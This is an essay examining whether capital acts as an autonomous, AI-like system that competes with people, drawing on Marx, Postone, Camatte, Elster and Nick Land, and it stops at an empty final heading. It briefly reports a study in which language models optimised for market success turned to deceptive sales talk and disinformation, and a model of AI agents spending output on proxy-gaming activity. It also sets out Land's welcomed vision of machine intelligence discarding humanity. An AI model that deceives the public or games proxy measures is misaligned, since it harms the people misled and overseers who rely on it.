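# Capital as an autonomous system that competes with people for resources: the analogy and its critics

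## The claim and the ideas it uses

In everyday economics, capital is something people own, such as machines, buildings and money, and use to get what they want. Some writers in political economy, philosophy and the study of artificial intelligence (AI) argue instead that the accumulation of capital behaves like a living or intelligent system with a direction of its own. In their view, it takes in energy, materials and human work and uses them to keep growing, whether or not the growth is good for the people who do the work. A stronger version of the claim is that this system also competes with people for what they need to live, and that with enough automation it could continue without them.

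The "it" in those sentences can stand for the single firm, the market, or capital accumulation as a whole. The essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* treats firms as AIs that maximise profit, and suggests that what made money used to be close to, but never the same as, what made people better off. A forum post, *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, calls markets superintelligent because people who trade produce more goods and services than unorganised people do. That conclusion depends on how well output measures intelligence. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) takes the widest view. It defines capital as a "historical agential system" made up of quantified value and whatever seeks to maximise it, including people, companies and whole nations.

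A claim about firms need not hold for markets or for accumulation as a whole, or the reverse. A firm has a board, a bank account and a plan, while a market has none of these. A firm can also go bankrupt in a year when accumulation as a whole speeds up.

### Why a firm reinvests

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) uses the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company's factory and machines are capital goods, produced things that people use to produce other things. CORE Econ's *Capitalist institutions*, a chapter of an economics textbook, limits the term to durable, costly inputs, which excludes air and free knowledge.

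Suppose the company spends $100 million in a year on wages, lithium, electricity and the wear on its machines, and sells its batteries for $120 million. The owners can spend the $20 million profit on themselves or put it into a second production line. If they build the line, they continue a circuit in which someone invests value to get back more value, then invests again. This circuit, for which Marx had a short formula, is capital as a process. The factory is capital in both senses, as a thing that makes batteries and as a stage in the circuit.

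The owners' freedom to choose depends on their rivals. If a competitor installs a faster line and cuts its prices by a fifth, the battery maker has to match the cut or lose its customers. At the new price, the same sales bring in $96 million against costs of $100 million, so it loses $4 million a year unless it also buys a faster line. CORE Econ explains that a firm without profits soon has no money to keep employing people and producing, and cannot borrow any. It shrinks and may go out of business. The textbook contrasts this with a badly run family farm. The family ends up poorer than its neighbours, but nothing automatically puts the farm out of business as long as the family can feed itself.

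Marx concluded that competition forces owners to accumulate capital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) discusses this view alongside several others, including John Maynard Keynes's view that owners of wealth facing an uncertain future would, other things equal, rather hold money or something close to it than build factories. The two views can be reconciled, because a battery maker that wants to stay in business must reinvest, while its shareholders can sell their shares and hold the cash.

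Prices also leave out some effects on other people. If waste water from the factory ruins a fishery downstream, the fishermen bear a cost that the $100 million does not include. This is an externality, which CORE Econ's *Glossary* defines as an effect on others that the decision-maker does not take into account. An externality can also be a benefit, such as cleaner air for pedestrians who will never own an electric car. A firm that dumps its waste can undercut a rival that pays to treat it, so competition may reward a harmful externality just as it rewards a faster production line.

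### Optimisers, agents and autonomy

An optimiser is a process that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that score high on some measure, whether or not it has a mind. To be reliable, it has to reach those outcomes from many starting points and recover when something knocks it off course. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing upwards, for example, whereas a billiard ball that is nudged comes to rest somewhere else. An agent is, more specifically, a system whose behaviour is well explained by its own goals and beliefs. The battery maker's chief executive, for instance, is an agent who wants a yacht and believes that a second production line will pay for it.

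Evolution by natural selection can optimise without being an agent. Grazing animals ate less of the cacti that had spines, so those cacti left more offspring, and spines spread over many generations. The result looks like the solution to a problem, though nobody posed the problem and selection has no beliefs about herbivores. According to Robert A. Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha thinks it is often legitimate to treat the cactus as if it were an agent with survival as its goal, but warns that treating selection itself as an agent tends to confuse. In economics, the battery maker corresponds to the cactus, and the competition that eliminates firms like it corresponds to selection.

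Okasha also found no general theoretical justification for the idea that selection maximises fitness, so a case for adaptation has to rest on observation. The claim that competition maximises profit or growth needs the same kind of evidence, because the disappearance of losing firms does not show what the surviving firms are good at.

Okasha also requires unity of purpose, meaning that an agent-like organism's traits evolved because they served a single overall goal. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, since human beings have divided aims and are still agents. The battery company would be hard for either of them to classify. In Alexander's telling, the inventor believes that technology improves the human race, the workers have families to support, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother at the end of the chain wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company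 must make a profit to keep giving any of them what they want. That shared need gives it some unity, though perhaps less than a cactus has.

Here, a system is autonomous if it continues in the same direction whatever the particular people involved want. It does not need a mind. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single culprit, gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler takes steps to rejoin them. Different people lead at different times. The essay does not call such processes agents, and attributes their persistence to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from the path. In the economy, the loop is competitive pressure. If one chief executive declines to build the faster line, a rival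 builds it and takes the customers.

Any one of the walkers can drop out without much effect, but the walk ends if they all lose their appetite. So a process may be autonomous with respect to each person and still depend entirely on what people in general want. Writers who call capital autonomous do not always make clear whether they mean that it is independent of each person or of people in general.

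Alignment is the degree to which a system's actual aims match those of the people it is meant to serve. If an optimiser has no mind, its "aim" is the measure it pushes up. The term is standard in AI research. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls an AI misaligned whenever the reward function by which it chooses its behaviour differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the idea to the economy, and argues that developers who build AI inside a system whose goal is endless growth would train the AI to pursue growth too. That argument assumes that an economy has a goal, which a critic would want to see established first.

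### Five separate claims

The view contains at least five claims, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

1. Capital moves independently of anyone's will.
2. It optimises for something other than human welfare.
3. It maintains itself as a metabolism does.
4. It competes with people for rival resources, meaning things such as land or electricity whose use by one party leaves less for others.
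5. With enough automation it could do without people.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. If a dictator diverts a country's electricity from homes to state factories, the fourth is true of those factories, but one person controls the whole process. An economy might replace all its machines over twenty years and still need human labor at each step. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that market order arises without anyone planning it and serves people's purposes better than planning could, which is close to accepting the first claim and denying the second.

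The first claim gains support if investment keeps flowing in the same direction under new managers, new owners or a new government. A harder test is whether it does so when most people object. Carissimo and Korecki write that most people want to protect nature and avoid war, yet capital keeps growing through environmental damage and the arms trade. They also grant that capital can grow through investments that improve nature, and that trade does better in peacetime. Their argument has a gap, because people who want clean rivers may still buy the cheaper battery. The outcome then follows from their choices and conflicts only with their stated wishes.

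The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory of "impersonal domination", which accepts this and keeps much of the claim. It holds that market forces are only the combined preferences of people with money and people with goods to sell, but that they still constrain each producer much as a hurricane would, without anyone having to intend it. Critics reply that people lose no freedom when their favourite food disappears from the shops because too few others buy it. Institutionalist economists have a different objection, that law and politics constitute markets. If they are right, changes in property or company law should change where capital goes, so the record of such reforms is evidence for or against their view.

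To test the second claim, an investigator has to find out what the process actually increases, then look for cases where that measure and human welfare diverge. The two often agree, since both sides normally enter a sale because they expect to gain. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports an experiment on cases where they diverge. It finds that optimising large language models, the AI systems that generate text, for success in a market can inadvertently make them misaligned. The paper points out that deceptive sales talk and disinformation usually harm the public, while the organisations that deploy the models may face consequences only if a court finds them liable. An experiment can isolate a cause that real markets mix with many others. But a language model competing for an audience is a participant in a market, so applying the finding to markets themselves requires a further argument.

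Testing the third claim requires physical measurements. A metabolism is the process by which a system takes in and converts energy and matter to maintain and rebuild itself, so the relevant figures are the tonnes and joules that go in and the share that goes to replacing worn-out capital goods. It also matters who makes the replacements, because the battery maker buys its machines from other firms and could not rebuild itself alone, while the economy as a whole makes most of its own parts.

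Testing the fourth means looking at who gets a resource, at what price, and whether supply expands when demand does. A data centre competes with households if it bids power away from them, but may not if it pays for its own new power station. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this competition. AI agents use an amount X_A of total output Y on activity that scores well on a proxy measure without giving people what they value, which leaves Y − X_A for human consumption and reinvestment. If Y is 100 and X_A is 30, that leaves 70. Whether people lose overall depends on how much the agents add to Y.

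The fifth claim raises a physical question and a financial one. The physical question is whether any chain of mines, power stations and factories could keep itself running without human labour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) addresses the financial question by modelling "breakaway", the point at which machines and "artificial labour" generate enough saving to pay for further automation without any saving from human wages. Owners remain in that model and do the saving, so evidence of breakaway would show that accumulation no longer needed workers' savings, but not that it no longer needed people.

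### Literal claims, models and metaphors

A literal claim, such as "The battery maker will lose money if it matches its rival's price with its old machines", is true or false of the world as it stands. A model is a simplified system with stated assumptions, and its results apply to the world only to the extent that those assumptions hold. Carissimo and Korecki assume that whoever controls a stock of capital acts to increase it, and describe this with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. To the extent that an owner gives the profits away, the model does not describe that owner. A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another to make some feature stand out. When Marx wrote that capital lives "vampire-like" on living labour, he was pointing to capital's dependence on labour, and nobody would try to refute him by showing that capital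 is not literally a vampire.

The three often occur together. The part of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that contains X_A is headed "Predator-Prey Capital Dynamics", but the equation would give the same results under a different heading.

Comparisons can also serve as arguments. *Learning from Learning Machines* describes listing the features that economic systems and learning machines share, then inferring that a further feature known to hold of one plausibly holds of the other. In one of its examples, contracts can never cover every eventuality, so they rely on a community's norms to fill the gaps. AI designers have similar trouble writing down everything they want, so their systems will probably need some grasp of those norms too. Such an argument makes its conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it, and each relevant difference between the things compared weakens the argument.

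Sentences about what capital "wants" are the hardest to interpret. "Capital wants cheap electricity" roughly means that firms with cheap electricity outgrow firms without it, which company accounts could confirm or refute. "Capital wants to replace people" might mean that firms that automate outgrow firms that do not, which the same accounts could help test. It might instead mean that something intends the replacement. That claim would also require evidence that capital has goals and beliefs that none of the people who own or manage it have.

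## Marx on capital as a subject with its own motion

Writers who describe capital as alive or self-moving nearly always draw on Karl Marx, especially a few pages of *Capital* (1867) that begin with an ordinary sale.

### Selling in order to buy, and buying in order to sell

A peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The peasant ends up with something to wear and no longer has the money. A cotton merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110, which is M–C–M. Because this sequence begins and ends with money, it is pointless unless the second sum is larger than the first, so Marx writes it as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM. Marx calls the increment ΔM, here £10, "surplus-value".

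Manufacturers follow the same circuit, with a factory in the middle. In Marx's example, a mill owner lays out £10,000, of which £8,000 goes on cotton, machinery and the like and £2,000 on wages, and sells the year's yarn for £12,000. Marx's explanation of the extra £2,000 is that the workers add £4,000 of value to the materials and receive half of it as wages. If the owner puts the whole surplus back into the mill, and the return stays at 20%, three rounds look like this:

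| Year | Capital laid out | Surplus-value | Capital for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10,000 | £2,000 | £12,000 |
| 2 | £12,000 | £2,400 | £14,400 |
| 3 | £14,400 | £2,880 | £17,280 |

Marx compares the accumulation of capital to a family tree. An original £10,000 yields a surplus of £2,000, which is reinvested and yields £400, which in turn yields £80. Each earlier sum also continues to yield its own surplus.

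The peasant has a reason to stop, because a person needs only so many clothes. The mill owner's £17,280 differs from the original £10,000 only in size, so any reason to enlarge the first sum is also a reason to enlarge the second. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits".

The aim has no end point, since nobody can finish getting "more", but this doesn't show that anyone has to pursue it. The merchant could spend the £110 on a holiday. Marx accepts this, but says the money would then no longer be capital. He also calls the owner's division of the surplus between spending and reinvestment a "deliberate act". So the circuit alone cannot explain why owners keep repeating it.

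### The "automatic subject" and its human owner

In the same chapter Marx calls value in this circuit an *automatisches Subjekt*, or "automatic subject". Many English readers have never seen the phrase, because the first English translation has the vaguer "automatically active character". Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling published that translation in 1887 under Friedrich Engels's supervision, according to The Nation (2025).

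"Subject" here is Hegel's term for something that remains itself through a series of changes and causes those changes. The mill owner's £10,000 turns into cotton and machines, then into yarn, then into £12,000. In the account books, only a sum of value persists throughout, and by the end it has grown. Described this way, value seems to make itself grow, and Marx uses images that fit this description, in which value lays golden eggs, fathers a son and has "a motion of its own".

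It is hard to tell how literally Marx meant this, because the chapter supports both a literal and a figurative reading. He writes that value is "in truth" the active factor, but he also credits it with an "occult quality", which suggests that he didn't believe in it as a literal mechanism. He ends by saying that M–C–M′ is the formula of capital as it appears "prima facie within the sphere of circulation", that is, to someone who watches only the buying and selling. In later chapters he turns to the factory and finds the source of the surplus in the workers' labour. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, treats the phrase as an analogy, while noting that recent critical writing widely takes it for granted.

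Marx places the mind in the owner, who is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will" only insofar as getting richer is the sole motive of the owner's business. So the goals and beliefs in Marx's account belong to a human being who occupies a role. If an agent must have goals and beliefs of its own, Marx's capital is not an agent.

Owners also do not live entirely for the role. Marx repeats a story that in the early 18th century, a Manchester manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect remarks from the neighbours. By the end of the century the town's manufacturers lived in some luxury, and their spending grew alongside their investment. Marx observes that some display had become a business necessity because it helped a firm get credit.

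Marx's best-known image of capital, a vampire that lives on living labour, expresses his theory that new value comes only from people working now. He calls machines and cotton "dead labour" because they are the product of past work, and argues that they pass on only the value they already contain. If a worker needs six hours to produce the equivalent of a day's wage, a seven-hour day gives the employer one hour of surplus and a twelve-hour day gives six. One mill owner told a factory inspector that ten extra minutes a day would be worth a thousand pounds a year.

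According to Marx's labour theory of value, profit comes from workers' labour, so capital could not keep accumulating after full automation. Most economists today reject that theory and explain profit in other ways, which removes this particular reason for thinking that capital must always need people. The argument that follows does not depend on the labour theory of value.

### Competition as a "coercive law"

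In Marx's account, competition between owners keeps them repeating the circuit. It makes each of them feel the laws of capitalist production "as external coercive laws", and forces each to keep extending his capital merely to preserve it. Marx says competition also drives overwork, which does not depend "on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist".

Marx cites a petition from early 1863 in which 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit children's working hours. The firms wrote that they deplored the evils of the trade but that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent them. Later writers call this kind of situation a multipolar trap. The petition is imperfect evidence, since big firms may have expected a legal limit to hurt their smaller rivals more, and blaming competition is convenient for anyone who employs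 children. Still, the firms asked for a rule that would bind them too.

Marx never set the argument out in steps, but it can run as follows.

1. Firms have to buy materials, machines and labour, and workers have to buy food and housing, so nearly everyone depends on selling something.
2. A firm that goes on selling below its costs runs out of money and closes.
3. Firms that put their profits into larger or better plant can produce more cheaply than firms that do not.
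4. No firm can stop all its rivals from doing this.
5. So an owner who wants to stay in business must reinvest, whatever else that owner would like to do with the money.
6. If an owner refuses, the firm shrinks and its customers go to rivals that did reinvest.
7. So accumulation continues whichever particular people own the firms.

Not every society depends on selling. Marx cites the economist Richard Jones on Indian peasants who farmed their own land with their own tools. Production in such a society could expand, but nobody had to accumulate capital to keep a livelihood. Marx also compares plantations in the American South before and after cotton exports became vital to the region. As long as they produced mainly for local use, he says, the work kept "something of a patriarchal character". Once they sold to a world market, using up a slave's life in seven years could become part of a business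 calculation. His description of the earlier plantations is generous, but the comparison is useful because the market changed while the owners' legal power over the slaves stayed the same.

The advantage of reinvesting varies by trade. It was large in cotton spinning and is small in hairdressing, and a firm with a patent or a local monopoly can survive for years while reinvesting little. Even under step 5, an owner has to reinvest only enough to keep up with rivals and may spend the rest. The argument therefore implies a minimum level of accumulation, but does not show that owners will always accumulate as much as they can.

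The conclusion of the seven steps is about particular people. The steps do not cover what would happen if most people stopped wanting cheap yarn, or if a government removed the need to sell.

### Three later readings

Moishe Postone, a historian at the University of Chicago, made the automatic subject central to his reinterpretation of Marx. Jay, in *After Marxism*, quotes a passage from Postone's *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) that calls capital a "self-grounding, self-moving Subject". Postone's lecture *Rethinking Marx’s Critical Theory* explains that in capitalism people get other people's products through their own labour, and that the resulting web of exchanges becomes "quasi-independent of the people engaged in those practices". It puts both owners and workers under pressures that have no particular location, so Postone thinks it is too narrow to describe capitalism as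 the rule of one class over another.

Postone calls the central mechanism a treadmill. Suppose weavers normally make 10 yards of cloth in an hour. On Marx's theory, the value of cloth depends on the labour time normally needed to make it, so 10 yards carry one hour's worth of value. A mill with faster looms makes 20 yards in an hour and for a while can sell them as if they had taken two hours. Once every mill has the faster looms, 20 yards carry only one hour's worth of value, so weavers must make twice as much cloth per hour to produce the same value as before.

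Postone argues that the treadmill comes from measuring wealth by labour time, and that competition only spreads it. Competition has a larger role in Nesbitt's summary in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject*, in which firms adopt the new method because they would otherwise go out of business. Nesbitt's version is easier to defend, because the prospect of losing customers gives a mill owner a reason to buy a faster loom and a measure of value does not. Postone's version has wider consequences, though, because it implies that abolishing markets would not be enough to end the domination. The lecture therefore places the Soviet Union in the same historical pattern as the capitalist West.

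Other Marxists complained that this left nobody to change anything. The review *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination* objects that Postone turns capital into a "closed identity" and makes class struggle secondary. Blunden (2005) asks how capital could ever be overthrown if it is the only subject, and calls the theory the basis for a religion. In *An interview with Moishe Postone*, Postone told Hamza and Ruda (2016) that capital approaches its limit as a curve approaches an asymptote, without ever reaching it, so it will not collapse by itself. People would have to bring about any change, by seeing what the productive powers around them could be used for. This is a reasonable answer to Blunden, but it weakens the case for calling capital the "Subject", since it means that people can end the process.

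Jacques Camatte, a French writer who came out of the communist left, went much further. In *The Wandering of Humanity*, Camatte (1973) says that capital has "run away", a cybernetics term for unchecked feedback, and that humans no longer control it. He says it has also "domesticated" them. People, including the owners of capital, have internalized its requirements and become its willing slaves, so the capitalist as a person disappears. The essay's next part, *Growth of Productive Forces; Domestication of Human Beings*, gives this as the reason the working class failed to free humanity.

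Camatte saw three possible futures short of extinction. People might become accessories of an automated system, change into a programmable species, or live in a "generalized lunacy" in which capital supplies whatever they desire but enjoyment always lies a little way ahead. Even the first, which Camatte calls the complete autonomy of capital, leaves human beings "an executive role", and he concedes elsewhere in the essay that capital needs human activity and creativity to keep going.

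Domestication explains too much. It can account for strikes, because capital absorbs the workers' organisations, and for the absence of strikes, because capital has tamed the workers. Camatte even allows that capital will adopt anti-pollution measures when the destruction of nature threatens it. It is hard to think of an observation that would have counted against the theory, and the essay offers none. Nick Land later took up the idea of capital as a runaway process and welcomed that process.

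The Danish philosopher Søren Mau uses far less of this language. *Mute Compulsion* (2023) takes its title from a remark in *Capital* that, once capitalism is established, the "mute compulsion of economic relations" is usually enough to keep workers subordinate. Mau distinguishes this economic power from violence and ideology, which act directly on people's bodies or beliefs. Economic power changes their surroundings so that they can get what they need to live only through the market. A tenant whose rent is due on Friday, for example, goes to work without anyone having to threaten or persuade them. Competition between firms exerts the same kind of power over employers. Of the three accounts, Mau's stays closest to the seven steps, and a reader can accept most of it without believing that capital is a subject in any sense.

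### Would Marx have called this a fetish?

Marx gives a strong reason not to take the life of capital literally. The opening chapter of *Capital* describes what he calls the fetishism of commodities. In a market economy, producers work separately and come into contact only when they exchange their products. A weaver and a tailor who have never met depend on each other's work, but each sees only that a coat costs so many yards of linen. Marx writes that a relation between people has taken "the fantastic form of a relation between things". He compares this to religion, where the creations of the human brain "appear as independent beings endowed with life".

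A literal reading can conflict with this. indi.ca's *How Marx's Capital Is About AI* declares that capital is a lifeform and that the way to see this is to "simply take Marx literally". It cites as evidence the sentence about creations of the brain that appear to have lives of their own, but in Marx's chapter that sentence illustrates a mistake. Carissimo and Korecki are more careful. They also quote Marx on capital's vampire habits and its lack of limits, but grant that the agency he gives it may be metaphorical.

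Defenders of the autonomy claim reasonably reply that a fetish in Marx's sense is more than an illusion. Marx writes that relations between producers appear to them "as what they really are", social relations between things, and Postone reminded Hamza and Ruda of this when they quoted only the better-known half of the doctrine. Explaining the appearance does not remove it. Marx compares the discovery of what value consists of with the discovery of the gases in air, which left the atmosphere unchanged. A weaver who has read *Capital* still has to sell linen at the going price, and if that price halves, the weaver may be ruined even though nobody intended it.

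Marx says the mystery of commodities vanishes when we look at other ways of organising work. A serf knows whose orders he is following, and a peasant family that grows its own corn and weaves its own cloth has no prices between its members. So the constraint is real, but it lasts only as long as people relate to one another through markets. Capital differs in this respect from an organism such as a wolf, whose nature does not depend on how its prey organise themselves.

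### Explaining capital through people's choices

The philosopher Jon Elster made a different criticism in *Making Sense of Marx* (1985). Elster is a methodological individualist, meaning he holds that any social event must in principle be explainable through individuals' aims, beliefs, actions and relations to one another. On this view, saying that something happened because capital required it is at best a promise of an explanation. Elster was especially critical of functional explanations, which account for an institution by its benefit to capital without showing how that benefit brings the institution about.

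The complaint applies to Marx's treatment of the English Factory Acts. He writes that, apart from pressure from the workers' movement, the limits on factory hours were dictated by the same necessity that "spread guano over the English fields". Employers were exhausting the workforce as farmers had exhausted the soil, and both needed restoring. But this need doesn't by itself explain how the Acts were passed. A reader who follows Elster would ask who voted for them and why, and whether they were thinking about the future supply of labour. Marx does supply much of this in the chapter, including doctors' evidence to Parliament, the inspectors' reports and the agitation of the workers themselves.

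The seven-step argument passes the test fairly well. Each step describes what owners want, what they can expect of their rivals and what happens to their money, and capital itself never acts. Elster accepted explanations of this kind and recommended game theory to Marxists as a way of producing more of them. The steps also hold whether owners are greedy, pious or saving for their grandchildren, so an observer who knows the structure of the market can predict the outcome without knowing the people. This makes "the logic of capital" a useful abbreviation. It does not support the stronger view of Carissimo and Korecki, who write of something like a will that can be "neither ruled nor explained in terms of its constituents", because the competitive argument, if sound, explains the outcome in terms of those constituents.

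### When governments and unions step in

Marx's own history of the working day counts against the view that capital has escaped control, because it shows Parliament shortening the day. Five labour laws passed between 1802 and 1833 did little, because Parliament voted no money to enforce them. The more serious Act of 1833 limited children of 9 to 13 in most textile mills to eight hours a day, and those of 13 to 18 to twelve. By 1850 the law allowed a working week of 60 hours. Owners still cheated. An inspector worked out that by starting a little early, finishing a little late and trimming the meal breaks, a mill could gain 5 hours and 40 minutes a week, or about 27 working days a year. But the limits held well enough for Marx to report that the health of the workers they covered had greatly improved.

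Governments have also redirected investment on a much larger scale. In early 1942 the United States stopped civilian car production, and within months the car makers were building tanks and aircraft.

Defenders answer that such measures change what capital produces, or how it may treat people, but leave the circuit running. The car makers still earned a profit on the tanks. The English cotton trade reached its peak in 1860, a decade after the 60-hour week. Postone adds that a union bargaining over the length of the working day has already accepted that working life comes in hours for sale. In Nesbitt's reading of the theory, conflict with workers is a main reason why firms automate. This does show that accumulation can survive a good deal of regulation, but defenders also concede a lot. The difference between an eight-hour day and one as long as the adults worked mattered a great deal to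 a nine-year-old in a cotton mill. If laws can decide that, then "whatever people want" can only mean whatever they want short of passing a law.

*Rethinking Marx's Critical Theory* tries to close this gap by arguing that governments are not free either. Every western industrial country expanded its welfare state in the 25 years after the Second World War, and began to limit or partly dismantle it from the early 1970s, whether conservatives or social democrats were in office. Postone infers that structural constraints were at work. The pattern is suggestive, but governments would also have moved together if they had copied one another or faced the same jump in oil prices. Postone describes the variation between countries as "different inflections of a common pattern", a phrase broad enough to include both Swedish and American health care. Camatte's answer is simpler but worse, because it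 treats every attempt to control capital as further proof that capital has escaped control. *The Wandering of Humanity* even counts the New Deal, the American reform programme of the 1930s, as one of the stages of that escape.

A law, unlike a single owner, can remove the fourth step of the argument by binding all the rivals at once. Marx records how some employers discovered this. Around 1871 the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn agreed among themselves to shorten hours for a fixed period while raw cotton was expensive. The richer firms, which both spun yarn and wove cloth, took advantage of the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

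## Capital as artificial intelligence: Nick Land and later models

In Marx's account, capital's owner does its thinking. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick until the late 1990s, thought capital could do without the owner. In his essays, the market does the thinking, people supply the raw material, and the end product is a machine intelligence that no longer needs them. Much of this writing is closer to science fiction than to economics, and some of it is barely readable. But it also contains claims about how economies behave, and two researchers have since tried to express similar claims as equations.

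### What Land took from Deleuze and Guattari

Land's main source is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They describe desire as the product of "desiring-machines", arrangements of bodies, tools and money that generate wants as they run, rather than as something inside a person. For example, a commuter with a suburban house, a car and a loan will go on wanting petrol, whatever sort of person they are.

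Deleuze and Guattari also supply the word "deterritorialization", for the loosening of whatever ties people and things to a fixed place, rank or custom. When a village's common land becomes a sheep farm that sells wool abroad, the land acquires a price and the villagers look for paid work. In the two philosophers' account, earlier societies restrained this process with taboos and rulers, while capitalism depends on it. They add that capitalism keeps making new ties to replace the ones it dissolves, a process they call "reterritorialization".

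Land restated this in terms of feedback. A thermostat works by negative feedback, correcting any departure from a set temperature. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces positive feedback, in which each sound comes back louder until the system howls. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) identifies deterritorialization with positive feedback. He says trade and industry excite each other in this way.

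*Anti-Oedipus* asks whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market or to go further into it and "accelerate the process". Williams's *Escape Velocities* (2013) says that Deleuze and Guattari advised accelerating with care, and that Land dropped the caution. The critic Benjamin Noys later named the position "accelerationism", a term he used disapprovingly.

### The thesis of "Machinic Desire"

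In "Machinic Desire", a 1993 essay collected in *Fanged Noumena*, Land writes that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ..." that has to assemble itself "entirely from its enemy's resources". The enemy is what Land calls the human security system, by which he means the states, families and personal identities that keep people as they are.

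The essay contains three strands of an argument, though it doesn't present them in an orderly way. The first concerns greed. Someone trying to turn $10 billion into $20 billion can hardly be doing so to satisfy a personal need. Land says such a person works as a "servo-mechanism", a part that keeps a machine on course, and compares the wish for more to an addiction, a desire that comes from outside and takes over the person. This takes Marx's idea of the capitalist as "capital personified" and removes the person's own desires from it.

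Land's second claim is that markets are the intelligence of an economy's productive forces. He says that removing the market to save the economy from capital would be like cutting out a worker's cortex to free the worker from false beliefs.

The third comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, organic molecules formed on the crystals, copied themselves better, and eventually no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that machines might replace living things in the same way, and Land applies the idea to capital, with people in the role of the clay. The clay hypothesis is unconfirmed, so it illustrates a takeover but isn't an established precedent for one.

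### Which parts can anyone test?

Positive feedback is the easiest of Land's ideas to check. Profits pay for better machines, better machines bring in more profits, and few economists would deny that this happens. But an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year, and so doubles every 35 years, already has this kind of feedback. The runaway growth Land describes would require the doubling time to keep getting shorter. Income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2% a year for well over a century, through electricity, computers and the internet, so feedback there does not seem to have made growth accelerate. The longer record fits Land's account better, since growth before about 1800 was far slower everywhere.

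Land also claims that means become ends, as when people who built looms to get cloth end up buying cloth to keep the looms running. If that were happening across a whole economy, the share of output that goes into machines and plant should rise over the decades, and the share that people consume should fall. National accounts record both shares, so readers can check this.

The "invasion from the future" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that a later event causes earlier ones, which d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, calls a near-mystical understanding of time. Land offers no evidence for it. A milder reading is that expectations shape the present. Another piece in *Fanged Noumena* gives the example of hype, in which products trade on what they will be later and predicting a trend speeds it up. This certainly happens, as when a company buys a site for a data centre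 today because it expects customers in five years. But the cause is a forecast that exists today, and the company has still bought the site if the forecast is wrong.

A third reading treats the future machine economy as an attractor, a state that a system approaches from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever someone drops it. This is a respectable scientific idea. Testing it would require comparing several economies with separate histories to see whether they all headed the same way, but the world has had only one global economy, and most national economies have copied from one another.

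Nothing in the mechanism does any planning, although the words "enemy" and "invasion" also suggest a hostile plan. Land describes machinic desire as "efficient and not aspirational", which in the terms used here makes it an optimiser, but his military vocabulary makes it sound like an agent.

### "Teleoplexy" and the question of approval

In 2014 Land restated the theory in a drier form and coined the word "teleoplexy" for a purpose that has become self-referential. He started from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's observation that production yields more as it becomes more roundabout. Someone who stops catching fish by hand for a week to make a net eats less that week and more afterwards. Capital accumulation repeats this step many times. Land argues that when most tools serve to make better tools, consumption is no longer part of the calculation.

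Prices play a large part in this account because they include forecasts. The price of a share or a patent depends partly on what it is expected to earn, so people already invest on the basis of products that do not yet exist. At Land's endpoint, which would be the economic equivalent of a machine becoming self-aware, the price system comes to value its own improvement correctly and directs money to whatever automates it fastest.

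Land's 2014 account is easier to argue with than his 1993 one because he concedes more in it. He allows that the theory describes something real only if such a process exists, that research might disconfirm it, and that explosions seldom last. He also accepts that a state might divert or abort the process.

Land has not softened his view of the outcome. Dean's *Notes on Blacceleration* (2017) opens with Land's best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Land calls mankind capital's "temporary host, not its master", and thinks the point of analysing capitalism is to do more of it. He gives little argument for wanting this, beyond treating the growth of intelligence as an improvement regardless of whose intelligence it is. A reader could accept all of his predictions and still work against them. It is also odd to urge people to accelerate a process that is supposed to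 run whatever they want, since the urging is pointless unless the process still depends on them.

### Techno-capital in Silicon Valley

Some of this vocabulary reached the technology industry about thirty years later. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a profile of Land, describes how people in Silicon Valley began in 2022 to talk of "effective accelerationism" and to call for an end to political and moral checks on technology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen then published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he called for deliberate effort to keep "the techno-capital upward spiral" going forever.

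Andreessen credits Land with the idea of a techno-capital machine but says the machine works for people, leaving out the half of Land's theory in which it discards them. The two men agree about the feedback loop but disagree about where the gains end up. The answer depends on wages, prices and ownership, and neither man settles it by describing the loop. Andreessen's manifesto also says the spiral needs "conscious and deliberate propulsion", which suggests that it isn't very autonomous.

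### Exocapitalism: an algorithm that doesn't mind who runs it

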